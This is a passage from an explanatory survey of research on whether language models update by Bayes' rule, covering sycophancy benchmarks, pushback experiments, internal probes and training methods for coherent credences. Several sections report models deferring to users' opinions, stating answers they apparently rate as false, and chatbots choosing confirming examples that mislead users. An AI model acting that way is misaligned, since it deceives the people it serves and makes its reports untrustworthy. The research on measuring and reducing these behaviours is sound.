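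Every model moved further toward the user than toward the third party. Starting from a probability of 0.50, this extra shift would take Claude Haiku 4.5 only to 0.52, but the smallest Llama to 0.76. Its size also depends on the method. When Atwell and colleagues asked each question five times with some randomness, the smallest Llama's extra shift fell from 1.16 to 0.35.

The user's opinion raised the error for some models and lowered it for others. To explain this, Atwell and colleagues took the cases where the opinion had raised the model's posterior and divided them by whether the model's posterior without the opinion was above or below the Bayesian one. Suppose the Bayesian posterior is 0.67. If a model has over-updated to 0.75 and the opinion moves it to 0.82, its error grows from 0.08 to 0.15. If a model has under-updated to 0.50 and the opinion moves it to 0.60, its error shrinks from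 0.17 to 0.07. Across the six models, the error rose by between 0.03 and 0.21 in the cases that started above the Bayesian posterior and fell by between 0.09 and 0.36 in those that started below it.

The error in the first group had to rise, because any upward move from a point above the target increases the distance to it. In the second group, the error would have risen only if the opinion had pushed the model's estimate past the target by more than its original shortfall. Atwell and colleagues don't count the lower error as better reasoning, since the opinion happened to offset a separate fault.

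### Problems with the target and the control

The calculated posterior accounts for E but not for the user's opinion. Suppose a model's prior for X is 0.40, and it gives E a probability of 0.6 if X is true and 0.2 if X is false. The calculated posterior is then 2/3. If the user's opinion is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a conditionalizer should move to 0.75, but BASIL would record an error of 0.08 for doing so and no error for a model that updated on E alone.

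An opinion based entirely on shared evidence adds little, so one could defend the target by noting that the user's only stated reason is E, which the model has already counted. But with direct questions, only the prompt without an opinion stipulates that E is true. In the other two conditions, a speaker merely asserts it. Someone who was only 80% sure of E after hearing the speaker should use Jeffrey's rule, which gives 0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.58. The right answer could therefore be above or below the target.

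Atwell and colleagues also asked how many times out of ten the model would predict X. In the conversation task, these prompts stipulated E in every condition, which solves the second problem. In the other two tasks, the third party or the user still only asserted E. The answers were also much less coherent, with errors of 0.28 to 0.53 before anyone expressed an opinion. The effect of the user's opinion ranged from a shift of 1.16 toward the user to a shift of 0.80 away.

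The comparison with a third party is cleaner because only the speaker changes, but it shows bias only if the two speakers are equally reliable. An extra log-odds shift of 1.16 is coherent if the model's likelihood ratio for a user's assertion is 3.2 times its ratio for a stranger's. Users' assertions might deserve some extra weight on matters they know about, but a factor of 3.2 seems hard to justify for forecasts about other people's conversations.

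The control can also hide excessive deference. GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.32 when a stranger supported X and by only 0.08 more when the user did. If the model gave the stranger's opinion too much weight, the extra 0.08 leaves out most of the overreaction. Atwell and colleagues suspect that quoting one supporter of X, and no opponent, hints at what the user thinks.

The most serious problem for the diagnosis is that the models made large errors even when the user gave no opinion. These errors ranged from 0.20 to 0.45, and with direct questions the user's opinion changed them by at most about 0.06. Some of this error comes from extreme answers, since about one in six of the calculated posteriors was exactly 0 or 1. When the researchers asked each question five times, GPT-4o-mini's error fell from 0.25 to 0.16 once the user gave an opinion. Large violations of Bayes' rule are normal in these models,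 and sycophancy sometimes reduces them, so they are not a distinctive sign of sycophancy.

BASIL therefore shows that the speaker's identity matters, but it doesn't establish whether the fault is an incoherent update, a coherent update from a false view of users, or a misreport. To test for an incoherent update, it would also have to ask the model how likely the speaker would be to state that opinion under each hypothesis.

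### Newer models and questions where users know little

A user's opinion can itself be evidence, and *Pander Score* reduces this problem by using 349 propositions about which a user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, such as whether daily social media use raises teenagers' anxiety by more than a certain amount. Other language models estimate the credence that each prompt and each response expresses, and screen out prompts that contain new evidence. The score is 100 times the slope of the model's log odds against the user's. A conditionalizer's score on these questions should usually be close to zero.

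Some prompts ask about the claim in conversation, while others set a task that takes the claim for granted. The second kind includes only tasks where the user clearly needs the truth, such as a doctor's request for a report based on a doubtful diagnosis. These are the scores of six flagship models from August 2026:

| Model | Conversation | Task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
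| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

If the user's credence changed from 0.50 to 0.90, the model's expressed credence would move from 0.50 to 0.65 with a score of 28, and to 0.82 with a score of 70.

A conversational score alone can't distinguish the three faults. The gap between the columns is more informative, because a model's credence in a medical claim shouldn't depend on whether the user asks about the claim or asks for a leaflet based on it. The gap suggests that models often write things that don't match their credences, which is a form of misreporting. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the two kinds of prompt also differ in wording, and a model might not treat text it writes on request as its own assertion.

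A model could also get a good score by never changing its answer. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted answers suggested by users and by credible sources, such as experts or textbooks. In half of the questions, the suggestion would have corrected a mistake. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 adopted the credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. System prompts that warned against deferring to users lowered both rates. A conditionalizer should give an expert's answer much more weight than a user's, so a low rate of agreement with users is not enough to show good updating.

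Older models seem to have ignored even differences in users' stated level. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with a user's wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an advanced student changed any model's rate by at most 4.4 percentage points. The four newer models that Shapira and colleagues tested responded to a source's stated record of accuracy. This could be progress, but a record of accuracy is also better evidence than a user's description of their own level. A model that treats such descriptions as uninformative could ignore them without violating Bayes' rule.

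### Pushback and repeated claims

A user who says "No, it's Canberra" both rejects the model's answer and supplies another. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated these parts in experiments on open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. A request to answer again contains no evidence, so a conditionalizer would not change its credences. "I think that's wrong" is evidence against the current answer, but it doesn't favor any particular alternative. Naming an answer supports that answer specifically.

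The models' behavior roughly followed this pattern. Tran took 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly and still got wrong when asked again. Asking more times corrected two of the answers, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Suggesting plausible wrong answers also changed many correct ones. Objecting without offering an alternative made the models' correct answers unstable but rarely corrected their errors.

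These counts don't show whether the models gave a user's answer too much weight, because Tran didn't measure how reliable the models thought users were. Tran also tracked four signals of confidence through the same conversations, and these signals could in principle reveal misreporting. For Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the conversation continued, even when accuracy didn't change, while the probability the model assigned to its answer's wording often rose. The score from a probe fitted to the first answers and then left unchanged rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one.

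The fourth signal was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. When a user had talked the model out of a correct answer, this probability was on average 0.85 lower for the new answer than for the old one. The model therefore seems to have repeated the user's answer while rating it as probably false. This would be good evidence of misreporting if the model took the user's message into account when it rated the answer. Otherwise, the low rating might only reflect its prior. The four signals also disagree so much that whether the model misreported depends on which one counts as its credence.

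#### More voices and more sources

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested the effect of repetition by different speakers. They began with 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in 30 out of 30 attempts. When other agents or documents in the prompt favored a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. If 30 consistent answers indicate a credence of about 0.97, the misleading material would need a likelihood ratio of about 31 to bring it down to even odds. (The true credence could be lower, because the sampling method favors a model's most probable answers.)

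They also varied the number of agents giving the wrong answer. On facts where the model had little related knowledge, its accuracy fell to 76% with one agent and to 60% as the number grew toward ten. On facts where it had more, accuracy fell to 90% and then 80%. Ten independent agents would be far stronger evidence than one, so the drop from 76% to only 60% implies that the model gave later agents much less weight than the first. That is reasonable if the agents are likely to share a source. The main error is more likely to be that the first agent got too much weight, though without the model's own likelihoods we can't tell whether this was due to incoherence or mistaken assumptions about the agents.

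Kawada and Kellis likewise found that repeated pieces of evidence have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects. They also found that the order of the evidence matters, which is harder to defend than the first result if the messages and what the model knows about their sources are otherwise the same.

Mere exposure might also make a claim seem more credible. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a language model gave higher truth ratings to statements it had already seen, but did not rate them as more interesting or important. Raising the truth ratings for this reason would be an incoherent update, because having seen a statement in an earlier rating task is not evidence that it is true. The effect varies between models.

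False citations have a less consistent effect. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested models on medical questions. In single messages, citing several fake sources raised the rate at which models gave in to the user from 1.99% to 3.08%. In longer conversations, it lowered the rate from 8.69% to 5.67%. If a model treated the citations as real, they should move it toward the user in both settings, and if it treated them as fake, they should not do so in either. The reversal therefore suggests an incoherent response, unless the fabrication was easier to detect in longer conversations.

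### Looking for an unchanged belief

Some researchers assume that a sycophantic model is misreporting its beliefs. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) treats the answer a model gives before seeing a user's opinion as its true belief, and calls it lying if the model then switches to the user's answer. But the user in these prompts claims expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley, so a conditionalizer would take the opinion seriously and might honestly change its answer. The first answer shows what the model believed before it had this evidence.

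*BrokenMath* (2025) reports a different check, on models that try to prove false theorems when a user asks them to. Its researchers asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the negations of the same theorems, and it tried in 97.7% of cases. They conclude that the model was following the instruction, not its own belief. This is plausible, but a request to prove something is also some evidence that it is true, so a model that trusted users too much could sincerely believe the theorem in one conversation and its negation in the other.

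Kawada and Kellis asked models whether a proposed solution satisfied a set of logical constraints, and separately gave them the same solution as an outside suggestion. Models adopted 93% to 100% of the suggestions that they had correctly rejected when checking. Even a coherent but mistaken view of the source can't so easily explain this conflict, because a conditionalizer with zero credence that a solution is valid would keep it at zero whoever suggested the solution. The models might have adopted the suggestion against their own judgment, or might not have judged it until asked. Asking them later wouldn't necessarily show which, because when the researchers altered a model's answer internally, its stated verdict could change to match.

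#### Measurements inside models

Measurements inside a model can show at which layer a user's opinion begins to affect its answer. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model answered correctly until a user endorsed a wrong option. They copied activations from the conversation without the opinion into the one with it, one layer at a time, and checked whether the right answer returned. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the right answer began to return at around layer 12, but signs of a settled answer appeared only at layer 17. Disabling a small group of attention components that carried the opinion removed most of the sycophancy and had little effect on accuracy.

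This suggests that the user's opinion influences which answer the model retrieves, rather than replacing a correct answer it has already retrieved. But an early influence could have several causes, including a reasonable weight for testimony, so the method can't distinguish an incoherent update from a coherent one based on a false view of users. The challenge "Are you sure?" worked through different components, which suppressed the original answer, so a result about stated opinions may not apply to pushback that doesn't name an answer.

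Shapira and colleagues looked for an overlap between sycophancy and ordinary updating. In two small open models, they found the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic, but also less willing to accept information from credible sources, even when it would have corrected a mistake. When they selected 1,000 weights using only examples with credible sources, about a third matched the original set. By comparison, repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. Deference to users therefore seems to be partly ordinary updating that gives the user's word too much weight. This fits the first two faults better than deliberate concealment, but doesn't favor either one.

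### When the user updates on agreeable evidence

Sycophancy can mislead even a user who follows Bayes' rule. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who tells a chatbot their hypothesis in the hope of getting more evidence. A sycophantic chatbot supplies examples that would be likely if the hypothesis were true, but the user updates on them as if they were unbiased examples from the real world.

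The coins from earlier show what happens. A user has a credence of 0.5 that a coin lands heads 90% of the time and 0.5 that it is fair, and is equally likely to suggest either hypothesis to the chatbot. In fact the coin is fair. The chatbot reports a toss with the probabilities of whichever hypothesis the user suggested. The overall chance of a reported head is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, exactly what the user expects. A head raises the user's credence in the biased coin to 0.643, and a tail lowers it to 0.167. The average is

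0.7 × 0.643 + 0.3 × 0.167 = 0.5

so a large group of such users would learn nothing on average. With reports of real tosses, the average credence in the biased coin would have fallen to 0.405.

Batista and Griffiths prove this in general. If users choose hypotheses in proportion to their credences, the chatbot's examples have the distribution that those credences predict, so the average posterior equals the prior, by the martingale property. Individual users still become more confident. Someone who suggests the biased coin and sticks with it will see about nine heads in ten reported tosses, and seeing nine heads and one tail raises their credence in that hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.975.

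The user's mistake resembles the contestant's in the Monty Hall case. A user who knew how the chatbot chose its examples would conditionalize on having received this report from this chatbot. The report would have been equally likely whichever coin was real, so its likelihood ratio would be 1 and the user's credence would stay at 0.5. The harm comes from a false assumption about the source of the evidence, and can occur even if users aren't biased toward their own opinions.

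To test the theory, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people for a version of a well-known puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Many people guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis and their confidence in it. After each of the first two rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The researchers assigned each participant to one of five versions of the chatbot:

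| Chatbot's behavior | Discovered the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradict the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praise, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% | not listed |
| Sequences that fit the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behavior | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Someone who guessed "increasing by two" might see 8, 10, 12 from the confirming chatbot and 2, 8, 14 from the contradicting one. Both sequences satisfy the true rule. The default chatbot had about the same effects as the confirming one. People who received random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule.

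The experiment supports the theory's main predictions, but some of the comparisons are weak. The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could easily be due to chance. In the random condition, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition. The task was also short and abstract, with little at stake. And the default chatbot may have chosen similar examples to help people check their hypotheses, rather than out of sycophancy.

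The evidence can mislead even though every sequence fits the rule. A chatbot could mislead users in this way without changing or misreporting its own credence, so tests that compare its stated probabilities with Bayes' rule would not detect the problem. Detecting it requires checking whether the examples a chatbot offers depend on what the user already believes.

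## Training models to update by Bayes' rule

Researchers have tried two ways of training models to handle evidence better. One is to have a model imitate a reasoner that follows Bayes' rule. The other is to reward a model for making its own probabilities consistent, which doesn't require such a reasoner.

### Imitating an ideal Bayesian

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Communications in 2026) uses a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, who reveals which one they prefer. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each user gives each feature a fixed weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and picks the flight with the highest weighted total. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, excluding the one who gives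 all four features a weight of 0.

The model has to infer the user's weights from their choices. The ideal reasoner, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts with equal credence in all 624 users. After each choice, it rules out the users who would have chosen differently and rescales its credences in the rest. It then recommends the flight that scores best on the average of the weights that remain possible.

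The researchers generated two sets of training conversations. In one, the recommendations came from an oracle that had access to the user's weights and was always right. In the other, they came from the Bayesian Assistant, which was often wrong in early rounds. The researchers then used ordinary fine-tuning to train models to predict these recommendations. The table shows the models' accuracy on new sets of flights after one round and after five. Guessing would give 33%.

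| Model | No extra training | Trained on true answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The Bayesian Assistant went from 58% to 81%. The original models learned almost nothing from the extra rounds. Both kinds of training fixed this, but training on the Bayesian guesses worked better in every case.

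The Bayesian Assistant is a better teacher than the oracle, even though it makes mistakes and the oracle doesn't, because its recommendations depend only on information the model has. After a round or two, the model can rarely tell from the conversation which flight the user will prefer. Suppose ten users have made the same choices so far, and five of them will prefer flight A next, three B and two C. The oracle recommends B or C half the time, based on weights the model cannot see. If A also scores best on the average weights, the Bayesian Assistant recommends it all ten times, so the model always trains on the recommendation that the evidence supports.

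With unlimited data, the oracle's answers should be enough. By the log-loss argument, the ideal predictor of those answers would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as a conditionalizer would. A model trained on the Bayesian guesses would give A a probability near 1, because it learns which flight to recommend, not how likely the user is to prefer it. The guesses are easier to learn from, but that may not fully explain why they work better, since Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added more examples. Another possible reason is that the oracle's conversations contain no mistakes, so a model trained on them never sees an assistant recover from one.

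### How far the skill transfers

The models also improved on tasks they had not trained on. Gemma's accuracy in recommending hotels was 37% originally, 53% after training on correct flight answers and 66% after training on Bayesian guesses. In a web-shopping task with descriptions of real products, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%. This transfer is useful because an exact Bayesian reasoner for shopping is hard to build, as there are too many possible preferences to list.

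All these tasks involve inferring someone's preferences from their choices. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) tested whether training transfers between less similar tasks. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate a Bayesian agent that also chooses its own questions. The three tasks were working out hidden logic circuits, recommending a film and guessing a secret word. Training on a task greatly improved performance on it, but models trained on two of the tasks did no better on the third than the original model. The experiments differ in other ways, but together they suggest that models trained by imitation learn a method for one family of problems rather than a general ability to update.

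Li and colleagues also found that showing a model the teacher's beliefs helps it learn. A model trained only on the teacher's questions and recommendations picked the user's best film 8.5% of the time. When the training conversations also stated the teacher's beliefs at each turn, this rose to 34.5%, compared with 41% for the teacher itself. On the circuits, a model that copied the actions of an approximate Bayesian solved 92% of cases, while one that copied an exact Bayesian solved only 64%. The exact teacher may have been harder to copy because it chose less predictably between equally good questions.

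Models can also be trained on the probabilities themselves. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a language model write thousands of short scenarios, for example about the results of a sports tournament, and turn each into a program that computes a posterior. For a question such as how strong a player is on a scale of 0 to 100, they trained models to give each number the probability that the program computed for it. This worked better than training on the average answer alone. It reduced errors on kinds of problems that were not in the training data and improved calibration on other benchmarks. But if the language model wrote poor assumptions into a program, the training targets from that program will be poor too.

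### Inside the trained models

A model could match the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without forming beliefs about the user. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) investigates this in the Gemma models from the flight experiment. The model trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true answers. The order of earlier rounds should not matter when the user's preferences are fixed, and shuffling them made no significant difference to either model.

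They then fitted probes to predict the Assistant's credences about each feature from the models' activations. The probes began to work in the middle layers, roughly layers 15 to 25 of 42. They were more accurate for the Bayesian-trained model, where their KL divergence from the Assistant's posterior was 0.35, compared with 0.45 for the other model.

Because a probe can find information that a model doesn't use, they also edited the beliefs. They averaged the activations from conversations in which the Assistant was confident about one preference, such as a low price, and mixed this average into the activations for other conversations. If a model acts on the edited belief, its recommendation should change when the Assistant's would and otherwise stay the same. They weighted the two cases equally, so a model unaffected by the edit would score about 0.5. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77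 and the other model 0.52.

This is good but partial evidence that the Bayesian-trained model acts on something like a credence. Many of its recommendations did not follow the new belief, and the edit worked only when it covered 33 tokens and eight layers. Copying the Bayesian-trained model's belief activations into the other model raised that model's score to only 0.61, so the two models seem to differ in how they use beliefs as well as what they believe.

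Finally, Tsvilodub and colleagues fed the decoded credences into the Assistant's own decision rule. Agreement with the Assistant rose from 0.84 to 0.86 for the Bayesian-trained model and from 0.69 to 0.78 for the other. The Bayesian-trained model was already using its decoded credences almost as well as possible, while the other model had information it wasn't using.

A model can learn to make better recommendations without stating much more accurate beliefs about the user's preferences. Qiu and colleagues asked models to rate these preferences on a scale of 1 to 5, then calculated recommendations from the ratings. Bayesian teaching raised the accuracy of the calculated recommendations from 48% to 72% for Gemma, but only from 34% to 36% for Qwen, even though the accuracy of Qwen's direct recommendations had risen from 37% to 68%.

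### Training on a model's own probabilities

Atwell and colleagues developed two methods that need no outside teacher. Both use BASIL's posterior, calculated from the model's own answers, as the target.

The first method, BayesSFT, uses the 200 cases from each of the three tasks in which the model's posterior was already closest to the target when the prompt contained no opinion. It fine-tunes the model to give that same posterior whether the prompt contains no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's. The second, BayesDPO, adapts direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The better answer in each pair is the probability closer to the target.

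They tried both on Llama 3.2 1B, the model with the largest extra shift toward users. The table shows the model's average shifts in log odds when it was asked each question once.

| Version | Shift from no opinion to third party | Extra shift for the user | Shift from no opinion to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

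BayesSFT nearly eliminated the model's extra shift toward users, but mostly by making it shift more toward third parties. Starting from a probability of 0.50, the original model would move to 0.49 after a third party's opinion and 0.76 after the user's. After BayesSFT, it would move to 0.66 and 0.68. This is surprising because the training targets were the same in all three conditions, which should have taught the model to ignore both speakers.

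BayesDPO looks better if we judge by the total shift in response to the user. When the researchers asked each question five times, this shift fell from 0.51 to 0.34 with BayesDPO but rose to 0.77 with BayesSFT.

Both methods also brought the model's posteriors significantly closer to Bayes' rule in all three conditions. But a model that answered 0.5 to every question would get a perfect score on this measure.

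### Penalties for incoherence

Other methods aim for coherence among related credences. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) pretrained models on artificial texts and then trained them further on texts the models had generated. The models' degrees of belief gradually became more coherent.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, adds a penalty based on Dutch books. A simulated trader looks for bets that guarantee a profit against the model's credences, and the model's training penalty includes that profit. The trader is bounded, which means it can combine only a few related bets, because checking every combination is too hard to compute. In the main experiments it uses two kinds of bet, with these guaranteed profits when the tickets' payouts add up to $1:

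a statement and its negation: |p(X) + p(not-X) − 1| / 2

two wordings of one question: |p₁(X) − p₂(X)| / 2

Credences of 0.6 in both X and not-X would therefore give the trader 10 cents.

Ordinary pretraining can leave a model open to exploitation by bets on different wordings of the same claim, even if it learns perfectly. Suppose half the authors in a corpus assert X and half deny it, and authors who assert it write 75% of the formal texts but 25% of the informal ones. The ideal next-token predictor gives X a probability of 0.75 in a formal context and 0.25 in an informal one. Both are correct predictions about text, but a user's formal style is no evidence about X, so the model's credence in X should not depend on it. More data would not solve the problem, because log loss scores each context separately.

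Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on simple facts, with and without the trader. Some versions also had a Brier penalty on statements whose truth was known.

| Training | Profit from statement and negation (median) | Profit from two wordings (mean) | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% |
| Facts | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% |
| Facts and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 | not listed |
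| Facts, Brier penalty and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% |

The trader made the model much more coherent without reducing its accuracy. The Brier penalty alone helped with negations but not with different wordings. Results were similar for a second model, Phi-3.5.

The Brier penalty was still essential. In an earlier experiment without it, two of four training runs produced models that did no better than chance on simple chains of inference. The failed models either gave everything a credence of 0.5 or held extreme credences that were consistent with each other but largely unrelated to the truth. Even with the penalty, one of four runs collapsed on a model with 7 billion weights, although different settings avoided this in a small follow-up.

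All these bets concern credences at a single time. A model could leave this trader with no profit and still update too much or too little on new evidence. Training a model to update would require further bets, such as the ones in Lewis's argument for conditionalization.

### The case for and against

Such training makes a model's response to evidence easier to predict. A model that conditionalizes will triple its odds for a disease when given a test result with a likelihood ratio of 3, wherever that result appears in the patient's record. Developers can also check a model's consistency without knowing the correct answers, so they can use these checks on moral questions or on forecasts of events that haven't happened yet.

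Making a model's credences coherent can also improve accuracy, but this benefit is limited. Dragonevskiy moved an untrained model's credences to the nearest coherent ones. This raised the share of correct answers from 52.7% to 61.2% for statements and their negations, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% for pairs of wordings. The drop is consistent with the dominance theorem, which concerns scores such as the Brier score, not the number of correct answers. Suppose a model gives a true statement a credence of 0.6 in one wording and 0.1 in another. Moving both to 0.35 lowers the total squared penalty from 0.97 to 0.85, but it also puts both credences below 0.5, so the model gets both wordings wrong instead of one.

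Coherence also does not correct a bad prior. As Dragonevskiy points out, logical bets cannot exploit a coherent flat-earther. They also cannot exploit a model that consistently overestimates how reliable users are.

The flight task shows that even an ideal Bayesian can have this problem. When 500 people took the user's role, the Bayesian Assistant did worse than the models it had been used to train. It assumed that all 624 sets of preferences were equally common and that nobody chooses carelessly. One careless choice could therefore make it permanently rule out a person's real preferences. The original models did well from the first round, apparently because they already expected people to prefer cheap flights.

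Training can also improve the probabilities a model reports much more than the decisions it makes. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on artificial data, weather forecasts and clinical notes. When they rewarded accurate probabilities, the reported probabilities improved, but decisions made in separate conversations improved much less. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions and barely changed the reported probabilities. Training on a mixture of both kinds of example improved both. A developer who trains a model to report consistent probabilities should therefore check its decisions separately, especially if the training was meant to stop the model from misreporting its credences to please users.

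This training may also make a model learn less from what people tell it. BayesSFT's targets don't depend on who is speaking, so a model that learned them perfectly would ignore a reliable expert as well as a mistaken user. A better target would include the likelihood ratio of the speaker's opinion, which BASIL leaves out. Atwell and colleagues also leave open whether users would be less satisfied with a more consistent model.

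Finally, special training may be unnecessary where a model can reason at length or run code. Some models matched exact Bayesian calculations this way on the protein problems. The models in the training experiments had at most 9 billion weights, and Qiu and colleagues don't know whether larger models or those trained to reason would benefit as much. Code also makes the calculation easier to inspect, but someone still has to specify the hypotheses and likelihoods, and the model has to recognize that it needs to do a calculation. The case for training is strongest for tasks like web shopping, where the evidence is ordinary choices and nobody can list the possible preferences in advance.
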